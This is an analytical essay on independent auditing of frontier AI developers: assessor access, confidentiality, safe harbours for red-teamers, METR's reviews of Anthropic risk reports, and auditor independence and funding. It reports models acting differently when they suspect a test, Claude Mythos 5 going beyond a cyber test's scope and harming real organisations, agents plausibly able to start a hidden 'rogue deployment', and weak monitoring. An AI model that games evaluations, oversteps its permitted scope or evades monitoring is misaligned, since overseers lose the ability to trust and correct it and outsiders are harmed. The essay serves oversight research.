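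An auditor who can only query a system may also be unable to tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a request. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because a language model's explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To test whether a model panders to users' politics, an auditor could ask it the same questions while posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. Similar answers would be reassuring, but only about those questions. With access to the model's internals, the auditor could check whether its activations distinguish between the two kinds of user. If they don't, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to users' politics.

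Google, by contrast, claimed in 2021, while lobbying the EU over its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as examining inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, but three of them worked at Apollo Research, which would gain from wider access. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper on access levels, so the two papers are not independent.

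*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries, arguing that every audit should include them at a minimum because they show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. An auditor who studied only the weights could overlook a filter that changes what users see. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than queries, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest.

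How much access assessors need probably depends on the claim they are checking. To show that an attack gets past a safeguard, a tester only has to carry it out. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or would never sabotage its developer's work, needs much more evidence, and developers make such claims when they want to release a model.

Deeper access would not provide all of that support today. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for UK AISI about overseeing AI models. They conclude that methods based on model internals are promising but not yet mature enough to replace the methods that are becoming less reliable. Some developers have started to use simple versions in their products, but the more advanced ones remain experimental. An assessor with full access might therefore still be unable to tell what a model is doing. But these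 methods are unlikely to mature quickly if few people outside the companies can try them on the best models.

### When the model suspects a test

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, some models can now solve fairly hard problems without writing out their working. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation.

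Given the 96% figure, an assessor can no longer assume that Mythos 5.2 believed the situation was real. The figure doesn't show that the model was putting on good behaviour for the institute, because a model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that this doesn't matter and act as it would have anyway. The test score alone can't show what effect considering this possibility had on the model's behaviour.

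*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and true and false descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

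peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a model that behaved better when it had been warned. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

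These two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added announced a test and also hinted that the test was about behaviour. Models may respond mainly to what the tester appears to be looking for. If so, a test could make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, and an assessor couldn't correct for this by lowering every good score by a fixed amount.

Several kinds of record would help an assessor interpret a figure like the 96%:

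- Records of real use in which the model faced similar choices. Hsu and Arnesen could find the gap only because OpenAI has such records.
- Results of the same test with and without information about its purpose.
- The full reasoning from each run, so that the assessor can separate runs in which the model dismissed the idea of a test from runs in which the idea changed what it did.
- Readings of the model's internal states, because a model doesn't always write down its suspicions.
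- Training records that show whether the developer had trained the model in settings resembling the test.

The internal readings can reveal suspicions that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it there. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the readings were counted as linking test awareness to a choice if a judge scored the transcript 6 or more out of 10, and 43% of transcripts met that threshold. cheema notes that the share for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. An outside assessor would learn more from all the scores and the transcripts behind them than from one percentage, especially if the model behaved differently in the high-scoring transcripts.

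A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of the 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute later rebuilt the situation in a simulation to find out why.

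Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any worrying result by pointing out that the model had thought it was a test.

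### Security, trade secrets and staff time

In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) propose a middle way between publishing a model and denying outsiders access. Under "minimal sufficient access", researchers get what they need for a particular question and as little else as possible. Structured access means giving them this access through a controlled interface. The researcher sends a request, and the developer runs it on its own computers, where the model stays.

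Casper and colleagues extend the idea to white-box methods. An assessor could run almost any analysis of a model's internals through an interface that prevents copying the weights. In another version, the assessor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, develops a test on them and submits it to the developer to run on the real ones. Assessors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, does something similar at nuclear sites.

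Developers' first objection is that access could help somebody steal or copy a model. These methods address much of this concern, but an interface can still leak information. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from the word probabilities it returned. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a few weights may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let somebody reconstruct the model. They conclude that developers need a way to object to particular requests and have somebody settle the dispute. They also admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, complete and secure.

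The July incident at UK AISI raises a security problem that this literature mostly overlooks. It involved no theft and no malicious testers. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, as a proper test of the model's abilities requires. It had also deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice for cyber tests at the time but has since changed. Developers therefore have good reason to ask assessors how they will contain a model, as well as how they will keep it secret.

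Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an interface cannot stop an assessor from remembering a document. A full account of how a developer chose and filtered its training data would be valuable to a competitor, and an assessor who works for several companies might accidentally pass on useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. This is a good argument for trusting assessors as much as employees, under similar contracts, though assessors may still add some risk.

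A developer can also reveal less. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI only told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This protected OpenAI's secrets and took almost no time, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. If the answer could change a release decision, the assessor should see the internal results, if necessary in a room where copying is impossible.

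The objection about staff time is the least dramatic but perhaps the most lasting. Somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise sensitive work, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest naming one person to coordinate the assessment and adopting common standards, so that each assessment doesn't begin with a new negotiation. They add that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessments voluntarily. That inference is weak, because a company that agrees to a week of queries may not think wider access is worth the trouble.

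The think tank RUSI also studied the security problem, but only for closed models and for access by outside companies and researchers, not government regulators (RUSI, 2026). *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends first that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. This seems right as a default. A developer that considers some form of access too dangerous should have to offer another way of answering the same question.

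### What an access agreement should settle

Time is the easiest condition of access to measure. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and at most one week with Sonnet 4.5, which is no more than a quarter of the code's minimum. The voluntary US scheme for cyber tests allows the government up to 30 days with a model.

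With one to three weeks, assessors can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat the ones that failed. If they have longer, the developer may change the model so much in 20 business days that they end up testing a version nobody will release. An agreement should therefore name the version to be tested, require the developer to report significant changes and reserve a few days for checking the final model. It should also require the developer to keep the tested version available afterwards so that others can repeat the work.

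An assessor with a larger computing budget can find rarer problems. If a model does something dangerous in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 runs, and a single run of an agent can take hours. Peralice's small experiment covered only one change to the prompt because such measurements are expensive. An agreement that promises three weeks of access but limits the assessor to a customer's ordinary rate of queries may allow too few runs to find rare problems.

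The two sides also have to agree on where the work happens. A remote interface suits most queries and some analysis of internals, while a secure room is better for weights and the most sensitive documents. Other industries have routine ways to limit leaks, such as accounts that expire, encrypted transfers, logs of every file an auditor opens, and access limited to what each person's job requires. If assessors test a model with its safeguards off, the agreement should specify whether the test environment can reach the internet, who watches the runs and who can stop them.

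Confidentiality clauses usually protect the developer's secrets, but they may need to protect the assessor's too. An assessor that has spent months writing test questions about dangerous biology won't want the developer to train its next model on them. The agreement can limit who at the company sees the questions and what they may do with them.

An agreement can damage an assessor's independence most by restricting publication. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) measures independence partly by whether the developer controls which systems an assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings become public. An assessor with excellent access but no right to publish is in effect a confidential adviser. This can still be useful, because the developer may fix the faults the assessor finds, but the public gets no evidence from the assessment.

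An arrangement like METR's for Mythos 5.2, in which both sides had a say in the text, can let either side block publication. If the assessor refuses to approve a misleading text, probably nothing will be published, and readers may assume that no test took place. The assessor should therefore at least have the right to say publicly that it did the work and that the two sides could not agree on how to describe it.

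The agreement can stop the developer from redacting a finding merely because it is embarrassing. It can list the permitted reasons for a redaction, set a deadline for the developer's comments and leave the conclusions to the assessor. If the developer and the assessor disagree over whether something is a trade secret, a person both accepted in advance could decide.

Redactions should leave as many plain facts in the report as possible, such as the number of attacks that succeeded. Readers can't check these facts, but Shlegeris points out that they only have to believe the assessor isn't lying. To accept a conclusion without the facts behind it, they would also have to trust the assessor's judgement. Bogen also recommends that evaluators define before a test which results would worry them, which makes it harder for either side to reinterpret an unwelcome result later.

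### Researchers who have no agreement

Many people who look for dangers in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave. To the company, this can look just like an attack. The company's terms of service may forbid such testing, and the systems it uses to close criminals' accounts can also close researchers' accounts.

Some researchers fear that AI companies will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they evaluate or red-team the companies' models or publish their findings, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024). Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute for independent access because they represent only part of the research community, are underfunded and are not independent of the company's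 interests.

They propose a safe harbour with two parts. The legal part is a promise not to take legal action against people who do safety research in good faith and in the public interest. The technical part protects these researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, since a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost access.

Two companies' policies already matched part of the proposal when it came out in March 2024. OpenAI had seen a draft and extended its existing protection for security researchers to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed people to stress-test and attack its models if they disclosed any flaws properly, but it made no explicit legal promise. It was unclear exactly which work either policy covered.

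The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research, and it supported a safe harbour similar to the protection that outside cybersecurity testers have. The comparison is a good one, but AI researchers depend more on the company than those testers do. Someone who finds a flaw in a program on their own computer can keep studying it without the maker's approval, but studying a hosted model requires a working account.

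The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a researcher, because a criminal could claim to be one. A company could reduce this problem by protecting anyone, whatever their credentials, who stays out of other people's data, does no more than is needed to demonstrate a flaw, and reports it through an agreed channel before publishing. Somebody outside the company should hear appeals, because otherwise the company could still silence a critic by claiming the research was done in bad faith.

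A safe harbour only helps with models that people can already use. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between the models a company's employees can use and those outsiders can use may grow. If developers keep their strongest models for internal work, researchers without an agreement will be unable to test them, even if a safe harbour protects those researchers from losing their accounts.

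## Commissioning an independent review of a developer's claims

METR had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. METR gave the model five tasks to help judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) said it was collecting evidence about the model's abilities, not verifying that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Four weeks later, METR published a different kind of assessment, which examined whether the reasons Anthropic gave in a report supported the report's conclusion. More testing can't replace this kind of review, because a developer can draw unsupported conclusions even when the tests are good.

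### A sound conclusion from a weak argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Part of that evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 20 people a single answer accounts for five percentage points.

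The other main problem, which a better survey would not have fixed, was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating it completely. That acceleration could add to the same danger.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic could not have used that evidence when it decided to release the model in February. The lack of public reports is also fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated part of its research might not disclose it.

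METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for corrections Anthropic planned to make. METR recommends reading the first. Publishing a review of the original report is good practice for any reviewer, because readers who see only a verdict on the corrected report won't learn how many mistakes the company made without help.

### What to settle before the review starts

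How reassuring a review is can depend on how its questions are worded. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. If Anthropic had asked only about catastrophic risk, METR might never have mentioned the threshold. The agreement between developer and reviewer should therefore list the questions and allow the reviewer to add others.

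The two sides also have to agree on what evidence the company will share. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts with and without redactions, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such questions matter because the company chooses what goes into its report. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its argument is coherent, but can't easily tell whether it omits an unfavorable result.

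Sometimes the company provides no information on an important point. If the reviewer assumes the worst, the risk estimate can be unrealistic, but a best guess can reward the company for hiding bad news. METR's May review suggests giving two verdicts. The first is the reviewer's best guess about the risk, using evidence from any source. The second is whether the company's own evidence supports its claim, with anything missing counted against the company. A company that withholds information then gets a worse verdict on its evidence, but readers still get an honest estimate of the risk.

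### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Its argument mainly concerned Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR and describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public version, but no other private records.

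Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. The Anthropic report relies on the limits of the models' capabilities, Anthropic's safeguards and its alignment training. METR based its judgment mainly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training.

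This makes METR's agreement less reassuring. Good alignment training or monitoring that keeps one model safe might also keep the next one safe, but if a model is safe because it isn't skilled enough to do serious damage unnoticed, the reassurance fades as models improve. Anthropic had already released two more models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, by the time the review appeared on 20 October, and METR's judgement about July provides little evidence about either of them.

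METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, but only to about 7% if they catch 30%. The developer would report the same clean result in both cases, so readers can't judge what it is worth without knowing how good the tests are.

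The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of how monitoring fails could help somebody evade it. But anyone who read only the public report would have overestimated how well the monitoring worked. The review corrected this without revealing the examples, though it could not give readers a way to check how much weaker the monitoring was.

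Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear unchanged. Still, a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group. If a company allowed three reviews and blocked a fourth, the public might never learn that the fourth existed.

### When the best evidence stays private

METR had much better access for its next assessment but told the public much less about what it had seen. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

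METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them significantly. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures help readers see where they are relying on METR's judgement. But METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders cannot tell how different it would have been.

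Buck Shlegeris calls this evidence-laundering. Readers who trust a reviewer's honesty can believe that a monitor missed 12 of 100 attacks, but they also have to trust the reviewer's standards to believe that the monitoring is "adequate".

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that outside groups can play a valuable part in assessing safety, but that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor needs definite claims to check and settled ways of checking them. AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has an established method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If companies report good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at the tests. In her view, the field can't develop proper standards if it has to rely on opaque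 judgements.

Cotra seems right about this, even when reviewers are completely honest. If METR publishes the evidence that persuaded it and not only its verdict, other researchers can learn how the review was done and point out mistakes, and the next reviewer can use a better method.

Anthropic argues for private access on the grounds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. This is a better reason for withholding a weakness in a safeguard than for withholding how much AI speeds up the company's research. Competitors might well learn something from knowing the size of that speedup, but governments and the public have a strong interest in knowing it too. A company that wants to withhold such facts could at least show them to a second reviewer, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on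 one organisation's judgement.

### One report on four companies

Companies may share more if the public can't tell which of them a finding is about. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This pilot study covered the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

METR tested the companies' best internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and studied non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. It did not start from the companies' own risk reports. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, METR organised its six main findings under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' defences would let them).

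According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing about it. METR did not report that this had happened. The word "minimal" matters because starting a small rogue deployment is much easier than keeping a large one going while people try to shut it down.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the companies. A government could use the public report to decide whether the industry needs stricter rules, but a customer couldn't use it to choose the safest supplier, and the worst of the four companies could go unidentified.

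METR also argues for assessing companies periodically. This makes particular sense for agents used internally, because they can cause trouble inside a company months before their public release, or even if they are never released.

The terms of METR's work in 2026 varied a good deal:

| METR's work | What METR could see | Companies' control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information from four companies | Could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed |
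| Test of Opus 5.5 | The model, through an API | Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

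The lightweight misalignment review appeared in full, while Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the acceleration assessment. This is probably because a reviewer with better access sees more secrets. So companies that grant deeper access may well publish less of what reviewers find, unless the agreement limits what the companies can redact.

### Four levels of assurance

The term "independent assessment" can cover very different kinds of review. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how thorough an audit is and how much it depends on the company's good faith, not how safe the company is. A company could therefore undergo a very thorough audit and fail it.

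Level 1 is an audit of one system over a limited time and with limited access, like the outside testing companies already commission. A reader of a good Level 1 audit could believe that the system did well on the stated tests on the stated dates, as long as the company provided the right version and answered questions truthfully.

At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole company as well as its products. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. Someone reading the audit could believe that the company's main claims match its own records. If the company claimed to monitor all internal use of a model, for example, the auditors would have checked the logs and might have noticed a team that the monitoring missed.

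Levels 3 and 4, the top two, are for readers who think the company might mislead its auditors. Level 3 is a step towards Level 4 and gives some protection against deception, but not enough to support a treaty between countries. Level 4 would provide continuous verification that holds up even against deliberate deception. This would be strong enough for a treaty, because even a government that deeply distrusted a foreign developer could trust the evidence that the developer was keeping to an agreed limit.

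On this scale, METR's misalignment review gave quite limited assurance, since it relied on a single document from Anthropic. The acceleration assessment was closer to Level 2, because METR could compare the report with other internal data. Neither was a full audit of the company, so these comparisons are rough.

The scale would make it harder for a company to present a week of testing as a thorough audit. But Cotra argues that access and independence are not enough if nobody knows how to measure the risk. Level 4 could one day prove that a company is honest about its tests, but this would not prove that the tests work. Auditors who read every record and interview every engineer might still be unable to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

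### Checking whether a company keeps its promises

Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower review in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company is complying with its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect costs, risks to information security, and damage to the company's reputation if the findings are bad, but think practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

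A company that wants an independent review has to decide who will do it, what they will look at, how they will judge compliance, what they will publish, how the findings will affect its decisions, and when the review will take place. For each question, Homewood and colleagues describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. A company could start with the minimalist option on some questions and do more on others.

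Suppose a company's framework requires a safety test before staff can use a new model. In a small review, an outsider might read the company's summary and ask a manager whether the tests took place. Someone reading the review could conclude only that the company has a plausible account of its compliance. In a more ambitious review, the reviewer might pick five models at random and compare the date of each test with the date staff got access. The reader could then believe that the company usually follows the rule. A comprehensive review might cover every model, let the reviewer question staff in private, and require the company to correct any breach before its next release. The reader could then be fairly confident that the company follows the rule and that a breach has consequences.

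The main advantage of compliance reviews is that companies could begin them now, because checking dates doesn't require anyone to solve the science of misalignment. The reviews would also fill a gap, since METR did not try to check compliance in its tests of Opus 5.5.

The weakness of a compliance review is that the company writes its own framework. It can pass by promising little, or by removing a promise that has become inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise about acceptable levels of risk. Vague promises are also hard to check, so a reviewer would often have to judge whether the company's decision was reasonable. Reviewers should therefore report which promises were too vague to check and which have changed since the last review.

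### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though Anthropic, one of the signatories, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could keep this pledge by partnering with an evaluator that only tests a model's abilities, without letting anyone review the company's reasoning or compliance.

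In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators and had announced its Accenture partnership before it signed the accord, so these steps are weak evidence that the accord changed its behaviour.

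OpenAI has also promised to let evaluators work inside the company. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both companies were expanding their work with outsiders while people still had doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. The end-of-December deadline for hiring external safety auditors is the first part of the accord that outsiders can easily check, though a signed contract won't reveal what the auditor is allowed to see.

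The best argument for starting with voluntary audits is that nobody yet knows what a good audit of an AI company looks like. A law written now might require the wrong tests or give auditors access to the wrong records, and it would be slow to change. Companies can try several arrangements within months, and lawmakers can copy the ones that work. The accord also covers six companies at once, so a careful company has less reason to fear falling behind competitors because it alone opened its records.

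Critics reply that nothing enforces the accord. A company that breaks it may be embarrassed or annoy the White House, but a voluntary promise carries no fine and gives no regulator the power to stop a release. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February, which shows that even a company that talks a lot about safety can change its mind when competition makes a commitment hard to keep. A company has the most reason to end an audit arrangement when the audit finds something serious, which is when the audit is most useful.

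The argument for a voluntary start is convincing for a year or two of experiments. It gets weaker the longer companies go without agreeing on standards, because the experiments are meant to produce them. The accord would be more useful if the companies had to publish their auditors' terms of access, including any right to veto or redact. Governments could then learn from the trial, and companies would find it harder to tighten the terms unnoticed.

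### Evaluators who work inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a permanent team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

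Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators, unlike today's outside testers, could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to employees. An outside reviewer who reads a finished risk report sees only the arguments that were kept in it, while an embedded evaluator might also hear from engineers who objected.

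Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership, whose work includes attacking models and testing safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which gives it a business interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic.

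According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and the company can't veto their conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the misalignment review. But the acceleration assessment shows that a company can let reviewers publish any conclusion and still remove most of the evidence for it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The evidence of closeness comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Accountants with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

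The comparison with banks supports Gyges's argument about authority. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. Anthropic can end METR's access, at least until a law requires it to admit evaluators. This could affect what METR writes even if nobody makes a threat, because its staff know that they could lose their best source of evidence if they write a harsh report.

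A commenter on Shlegeris's post compared this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which kept quiet about fraud at the energy company Enron because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension is worrying, but replied that his own organisation, Redwood Research, depends less on official relationships with AI developers and would survive losing them, though it would be a setback. Assessors who depend less on developers can speak more freely, but they usually have less access to the developers' information.

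METR's record gives some reason to think that its closeness to Anthropic has not stopped it from criticizing the company. METR called Anthropic's report inadequate while Anthropic had a veto, and in November it suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. But METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low, so it is still unknown what would happen if it wanted to tell the public that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

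Embedded evaluators will probably grow closer to their hosts over time, even if they begin with no ties. They eat lunch with the people whose work they judge and may come to share those people's view of what counts as a normal risk. Evaluators could serve for a fixed period and then leave, though a team of six would lose much of what it had learned with each rotation. Another solution is for the embedded evaluators to gather records and report incidents, while colleagues who have never worked at the company decide what the evidence shows. Those colleagues would need to see the evidence unredacted, and the company would have to agree to this before it knew what the evidence was.

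## Keeping assessors independent, competent and funded

METR investigated after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and that METR ran it on a model from the same family as those used in the attack. Nothing suggests that the credits changed METR's findings, but without them METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or do less. OpenAI could therefore affect how thoroughly outsiders examined its own accident.

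An assessor's verdict is useful if the assessor could have found a problem and would have reported it. Finding problems takes both access and skill, and skill is scarce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Skill also affects independence, because an assessor who doesn't understand a strange result has little choice but to accept the developer's explanation, even if the developer pays them nothing.

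### Who pays and who chooses

The usual safeguard is a rule that an assessor's pay must not depend on its findings. California's new law on AI verifiers contains such a rule. So does AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, whatever the auditor finds. If a harsh report lowers the chance of another contract next year from 90% to 50%, it reduces the auditor's expected revenue for that year by $800,000.

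The main arrangements differ in who could make an assessor regret a harsh report.

| Arrangement | Who uses it now | What a harsh report could cost the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and chooses | Anthropic with Accenture; Illinois from 2028 | The next contract |
| The developer pays and a public body chooses | No known example for frontier AI | Little, unless the public body is also unhappy |
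| An industry levy | No known example for frontier AI, but common in other industries | Little from one company, but the whole industry may press for changes |
| Public money | UK AISI, the US centre, the EU's panel of 60 experts | Its budget or its director |
| Philanthropy | METR and other non-profits | Access to models, and possibly donors' support |

Thurnherr and colleagues point out that developers stand to gain the most from advanced AI, which is a good argument for making them pay for assessments. But a developer that also chooses its assessor can look for a lenient one. Other professions limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies would struggle to stay below that, since even with five equal clients it would get 20% of its fees from each.

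The best evidence for having someone other than the company choose its assessor comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For some of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

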